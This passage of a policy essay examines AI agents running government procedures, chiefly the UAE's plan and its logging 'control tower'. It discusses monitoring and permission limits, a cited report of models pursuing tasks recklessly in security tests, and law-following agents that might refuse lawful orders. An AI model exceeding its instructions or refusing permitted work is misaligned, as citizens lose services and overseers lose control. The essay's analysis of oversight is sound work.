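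The analysis covered 1,198 people. Trust in government averaged 3.21 among those who read about officials doing the work and 3.71 among those who read about AI doing it and the benefits. But the second group also felt a greater loss of control, averaging about 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.14 for the first. Among people who read any of the warnings about AI, that average was about 5.4, and trust was lower than among those who read about officials. Between 66 and 71 percent of people who read a warning wanted the government to use less AI.

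Wuttke and colleagues fear a "failure by success", in which early gains encourage governments to use more AI until people notice what they have given up. The experiment shows that such a reaction is possible, but it measured responses to a few paragraphs, not to years of using a service. The comparison was also uneven, because no participants read that officials had become faster or that officials can be inconsistent and hard to challenge. Some of the gain in trust may therefore have come from the promise of better service, and some of the loss from hearing about faults that human offices can also have.

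Even a perfect survey could not settle which decisions a government should delegate to AI. If many people feel they have lost control, the government should take that seriously, because they may stop trusting it or cooperating with it. But most people will never be subject to the decision in question, and their preference for a human does not resolve the complaint of someone whom a human misjudges. Likewise, if most people were comfortable with automation, parents could still object to losing a child on a machine's judgement.

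Coglianese suggests in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* that people who now want human decisions may in time demand that governments use AI. Acting on their current preference can lead to worse decisions, as it did in Flint, Michigan. Flint had a machine learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under community pressure, the city stopped using the tool and went back to human judgement, which was far less successful.

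## Should AI agents be allowed to run whole government procedures?

A law can require that only a human judge may order the removal of a child, because the order is a single act at a known moment. Reserving a role for a human is harder when an AI agent runs the whole procedure. The agent collects the records, writes to the people involved and decides what goes into the file, so an official who keeps the final decision may have little control over the information behind it.

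### Choices that nobody sees

Suppose a cook asks a government agent to renew a work permit that expires in three weeks. The cook changed restaurants in June after a dispute over unpaid wages, and the old restaurant never updated its records. The agent can search state registers and send messages. At every step, it has to settle something that its instructions leave open:

| Step | What the agent has to choose |
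|---|---|
| Interpret the request | Whether a change of employer makes this a renewal or a new application |
| Look up records | Which registers to search, and which entry to believe when two restaurants list the cook as staff |
| Ask for documents | Whether to accept a blurred photograph of the contract |
| Write to the employer | Which restaurant to contact, how much to reveal and how long to wait |
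| Deal with silence | Whether to send a reminder, telephone, or treat no reply as a no |
| Summarise the file | Whether to mention the wage dispute |
| Close the case | Whether to approve, refuse or pass the case to an official |

Suppose the agent writes to the old restaurant, gets no answer, and leaves the wage dispute out of its summary. An official reads that the employer did not confirm the job and refuses the permit. That decision is reasonable given the summary, but the mistake came several steps earlier, and the official had no reason to look for it.

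Human clerks make small choices like these too, and their managers don't check most of them. But a clerk who sees two employers on file may ask a colleague, while an agent that tends to use the older entry will probably do so for every cook who has changed jobs.

Small error rates also add up over many steps. If an agent makes 20 choices per application, gets each one right 99 percent of the time and never corrects itself, about 18 percent of applications will contain at least one mistake. Reducing that to 1 percent would require about 99.95 percent accuracy at each step. Real agents catch some of their own mistakes, and many mistakes are harmless, so the share of applicants harmed could be much lower. An official could check all 20 choices, but at a minute each this might take as long as handling the application without an agent. An agency can't rely on published benchmark scores instead,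 because Rystrøm and colleagues found that none of the benchmarks they reviewed met all their criteria for testing agents in government.

The cook can at least appeal a refusal. If the agent had told the cook at the start that people who change employers cannot renew, the cook might never have applied. There would then be no decision for a court to review and no error for an auditor to count.

### The United Arab Emirates' plan

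The cook's case may soon be real. In April 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that AI agents would deliver half of government services within two years. The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026) quotes his description of AI: "It analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time."

The first agents, launched in May, have more modest jobs, mostly on the lower steps of delegation. According to The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026), one supports the teams that buy goods for the state, one helps verify data in tax audits, one finds information for customer service staff, and one helps run IT systems.

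In November the UAE Cabinet approved a strategy for AI agents and a shared platform, FedAI, on which federal bodies will build and run them. It also reviewed the launch plan for Mira, a "concierge" agent that should be available from March 2027 to everyone who uses federal services, as the state news agency WAM reports in *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). Mira's first uses will include issuing and renewing work permits and passports, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026).

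The strategy aims to cut the time government operations take by at least half and to improve the "quality and accuracy" of the results by 90 percent. The accuracy target is hard to interpret. An office that gets 83 of every 100 cases right cannot get 90 percent more of them right. If the target means 90 percent fewer mistakes, that office would have to go from 17 mistakes per 100 cases to about two. Nobody could confirm that improvement unless the office had measured its mistakes before it started using agents. Time is much easier to measure, so ministries may concentrate on speed.

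### What counts as half?

The April announcement was about services that agents deliver, but WAM describes the November strategy's target as a transition to "models supported by Agentic AI" across half of operations, services and procedures. An agent can support a service without delivering it, for example by finding the right page for a call-centre worker.

Government bodies will also help decide which systems count as agentic. Gulf News' *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations* describes a self-assessment for this, based on technical and operational criteria. Since the government will judge its ministries partly by how fast they adopt AI, ministries have a reason to apply the criteria generously.

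In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at Reem Finance, says the UAE can reach its 50 percent target if it counts services that AI merely assists, especially simple ones with many users. He thinks trust and accountability problems still limit fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. Manish Ranjan of the research firm IDC says the UAE has the computing power, but expects redesigning policies and workflows to take several years.

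It also matters whether the target counts services or cases. Suppose a ministry offers ten services, and permit renewals make up 90 percent of its cases. If agents took over five of the other services, the ministry would reach its target while officials still handled more than 90 percent of cases. If agents took over only renewals, the ministry would report 10 percent of services. A more informative figure would be the share of decisions that agents make without an official, with refusals counted separately.

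Some of the work involves little direct contact with the public. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs wants to convert 75 percent of its operations and services, and its aims include finishing strategies, policies and legislation sooner, according to Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*. The minister, Mohammad Al Gergawi, says that agents do not replace people. His claim is more plausible for an agent that helps draft a policy paper than for one that renews permits from start to finish.

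### The red line and the critics

The UAE's minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, says officials assessed every government service before choosing the target and found that about 70 percent could tolerate some use of AI. The government is not considering agents for the other 30 percent because the risk of a mistake was too high. Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services* reports that every federal agent will have to connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions and reasoning, and that people and AI systems will audit the logs. Al Olama says the institution that deploys an agent is responsible for any harm to citizens, and he calls decisions that affect someone's livelihood "a red line".

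That red line would have ruled out Robodebt and MiDAS. But it is hard to reconcile with Mira's first uses, because a foreign worker who loses a work permit usually loses their livelihood too. One solution is to let Mira collect documents and grant simple renewals while officials handle everything else, much as Canada does with visitor visas. This would remove the most obvious danger, but the cook's case shows that an agent can still cause a refusal when an official signs it.

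The plan's best-known critics are Gabriela Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, and Emilija Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation. In *Beware of Government by AI*, they call it "reckless". They argue that an agent's mistake can affect thousands of people before anyone notices, and that nobody can trace the cause by the time the harm appears, because each step builds on the last. They also fear that citizens will have to prove the state wrong. One of their examples is a migrant worker who loses the right to stay because a system cannot interpret an employer's filings.

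Ramos and Stojmenova Duh draw their evidence from older systems, including Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Idaho's care formula. None of these involved an agent, so they show how governments have used automation rather than how agents behave. They also object that the UAE will judge ministries by "speed of adoption" and "mastery of AI", but they leave out the third measure in the April announcement, "quality of implementation". Still, a ministry could implement an agent very well without checking whether the right people got their permits.

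The control tower partly addresses the worry that the causes of mistakes can't be traced. If the log records that the agent wrote to the old restaurant, an investigator can find the mistake. The agent's own account of its reasoning would be less reliable evidence.

The number of decisions also makes auditing difficult. Presight, an Abu Dhabi company, says it processes two million decisions a day within the UAE government, according to The National's *Brave new world* (2026). Many of these may be trivial, but if one in 1,000 were wrong, there would be 2,000 mistakes a day. Auditors who checked a random 1 percent of decisions would find about 20 of the mistakes, which could be enough to reveal a pattern. This would take 200 auditors, each checking 100 decisions a day. A log can therefore help officials correct an agent, but most of the people affected on the first day would still have to complain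 themselves.

Who reads the log also matters. Computer Weekly's *UAE's push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability* (2026) reports experts' warnings that rules on paper must become working controls. The control tower is one such control, but the government runs both the tower and the agents it monitors. The UAE's Federal National Council is half elected and mainly advisory, so voters have little power to act on what an audit finds.

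### The case for agents

Slow procedures also harm people, and agents could remove much of the waiting. In *Brave new world*, Amr Kamel, who runs Microsoft in the UAE, describes a permit application that identifies missing documents before the applicant submits it. Magesh and colleagues suggested something similar for unemployment claims in Colorado. An agent could also call the employer, translate the reply and update the file the same day.

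Agents could help people whom government offices serve badly. Mira is meant to let people deal with the government in their own language, which is valuable in a country where most residents come from abroad. In the United States, an agent could answer every food-stamp applicant who calls for the required interview, even at midnight. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, imagines a personal concierge that deals with every government website on a citizen's behalf.

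People who never apply for benefits may gain the most from AI agents. A widow may not know that a survivor's pension exists, even though the state already has records of her marriage and of her spouse's death and insurance contributions. Conventional software can match these records if they are complete. An agent could also help when they aren't, by finding the missing certificate, filling in the claim and asking her to confirm it. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh worry that automation does the most harm to people with little time, money or knowledge of the language, but those people also struggle most with forms and queues. Whether an agent helps them depends largely on what its mistakes can do to them.

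A state-run concierge acts as an adviser to citizens but is also part of the government. The cook might mention some weekend work for cash without realising that the information could reach a tax-auditing agent. If the law lets the concierge pass such information on, people with something to hide will avoid the service, and so will many who only fear that they have something to hide. A government that wants to reach people who are wary of it should decide before the launch whether the concierge may share what they tell it.

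### Overreach, vendors and lost skills

An AI agent may exceed its instructions. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that its models had pursued their tasks recklessly during security tests. A government agency should therefore restrict what an agent can do as well as what it is told to do.

Dependence on vendors develops more slowly. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that 17 companies and other partners have joined FedAI. WAM's *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships* (2026) reports that nine technology companies, including Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle and Presight, will help train federal employees. Vendors know their products well, but some of these companies sell the kind of system the trainees will have to judge. Employees also need someone with no stake in the sale to teach them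 how to tell when an agent isn't worth using.

FedAI reduces the dependence in one respect, because ministries should be able to switch models. It will give them access to several commercial models and to open-source models on government-controlled infrastructure. They would still have to retest every procedure after a switch, because a new model may make different choices about the cook's file. Because all ministries will share a single gateway, one fault or attack could also interrupt many services at once.

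Britain's benefits department, DWP, had such an interruption on Thursday 26 November 2026, when it detected a cyberattack and took its online services offline as a precaution. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the attackers had used AI. Downing Street said only that the attack's speed and nature suggested this (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*).

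LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* reports that DWP put 600 extra staff on its telephone lines and kept its jobcentres open. Universal Credit's online platform returned on 2 December, but people making new claims still had to prove their identity by phone or in person, according to LBC's *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack*. DWP promised to backdate delayed claims and not to penalise people who could not report a change because of the attack.

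About 8.4 million people receive Universal Credit, so there was one extra member of staff for every 14,000 of them. The telephone lines could not replace the website, and the Department for Work and Pensions asked people to call only if their problem was urgent (*Temporary disruption to some DWP online services*). The department's payment systems, which make about 2.5 million regular payments a day, kept working. Automation therefore helped protect claimants during the attack, while staff dealt with people the remaining systems could not serve.

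The outage is only indirect evidence about agents, because DWP did not depend on them to run these procedures. But the department coped partly because it had a rehearsed plan and employees who knew the benefits. An agency that had let agents handle its claims for ten years could still hire people to answer telephones, but it would struggle to find anyone who could take a disputed claim from beginning to end.

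### A state that no longer needs its citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a danger that would remain even if every agent did its job well. Governments have needed people to pay taxes out of their earnings, staff offices and serve in the army. This gives citizens some power, because they can strike, leave or refuse to cooperate, and it gives rulers a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI does most of the work, the state can raise money and enforce its decisions without its citizens. It then has less reason to serve them, and they have less power to make it do so. This can happen without anyone planning it, through many separate decisions to use AI because it is cheaper and better.

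Officials are part of that power. A large unlawful scheme normally needs the help of many people, and any of them can refuse, delay or talk to a journalist. In 1972 the White House gave the head of the US tax agency, Johnnie Walters, a list of the president's political opponents to investigate. Walters took it to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, and they agreed to do nothing. An obedient AI agent running tax audits could have opened the investigations within minutes.

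This protection often fails, as it did in Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. But some orders are never given because they might be refused, so the protection is probably more valuable than the recorded failures suggest.

One reply is that states can serve people whose work they don't need. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians compete for their votes. The UAE has long had large oil revenues and doesn't tax personal income, yet WAM reports that its main housing programme has issued more than 75,000 support decisions since 1999, worth over 54 billion dirhams (about $15 billion). These examples show that a state can be generous without depending on its citizens' wages, but they are less reassuring about whether citizens have the power to keep it generous. Pensioners can rely on their votes only if officials and soldiers respect election results, and citizens who receive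 housing as a gift may have no way to demand it if the state stops giving.

The argument is also stronger for some procedures than for others. Citizens lose little influence over a government when an agent renews passports. They would lose much more if agents replaced tax inspectors, police officers and soldiers, and AI also replaced most private-sector jobs. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with all these changes together, so their argument is a weak reason to reject an agent that issues permits and a stronger reason to keep people in the parts of government that use force.

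### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

Another reply is to build agents that can refuse orders. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that developers design agents to obey the law even when the people they work for tell them to break it. They call the alternative "AI henchmen", agents loyal to their users but indifferent to the law. They consider the case for law-following agents especially strong in government, where an unlawful order has the power of the state behind it.

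Such agents could be a better check than officials in some ways. They have no careers to protect, and if one copy refuses to investigate political opponents, the others will probably refuse too. A refusal is also harder to ignore than a warning, because the work does not get done.

However, somebody has to decide what the law means. While the Dutch Council of State upheld full repayment of childcare benefits, a law-following agent would have billed families for the full amount, though an official might have found a way to spare some of them. If every agent misread a statute in the same way, the whole government would make the same mistake or refuse the same lawful order. A government that controls its agents' training could also retrain them to carry out unlawful orders, or replace them with a model that never refused such orders. Law-following agents can limit the state only if outsiders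 can test them and courts can order the government to stop using altered versions.

### Limits on an agent's authority

An agency can reduce many of these risks by limiting an agent's permissions. The permit agent needs to read employment records, write to employers and grant simple renewals, but not to cancel permits, open a tax investigation or change its own permissions. The agency should enforce these limits in the software that connects the agent to other systems, because an agent can break a written instruction that it misunderstands.

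Al Olama compares the UAE's permissions to the "maker and checker" rule in banks, where one person prepares a transaction and another approves it. The rule works poorly if the checker is another copy of the same model, which may also rely on the older employment record.

An AI agent can have technical permission to act without having legal authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing protocols can confirm that an agent had permission, but not who is legally responsible or whether anyone validly gave it the authority. The paper proposes registering every agent to an identified legal person, checking each act against the relevant law as it happens, and making the agent's authority revocable. This design still needs testing in practice. It might stop an agent from refusing a permit without a hearing, but it would not stop one from writing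 to the wrong restaurant, because that breaks no law.

Mistakes of that kind do less harm if the agent's actions are easy to undo. The cook's existing permit could stay valid until the case is over, so that the cook could keep working even if a message went unanswered. The agent could send a reminder or request a document by itself, but an official would have to approve any step that ends someone's right to work. Some actions look minor but cannot be undone, such as telling an employer about a wage complaint, so the agent should need approval before it discloses sensitive information.

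The log should record what the agent searched, what it found and left out, whom it contacted and which version of the model was running. Applicants should be able to see the parts that concern them, because the cook would immediately notice the wrong restaurant's name, while an auditor might miss it. If the agent advises someone not to apply, that person should get the advice in writing, with a way to apply anyway.

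An official who hears an appeal should start from the original records, not the agent's summary, and should be able to accept new evidence and change the result. Applicants also need a way to reach that official without going through the agent.

That official has to know how to do the work. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 applications a year and has its officials handle a random 5 percent from start to finish to stay in practice. At two hours each, this would take 10,000 hours a year, or about six full-time employees. Six people could not process all the applications during an outage, so the agency would also need trained reserves, regular rehearsals with the AI agent switched off, and a rule for whom to help first.
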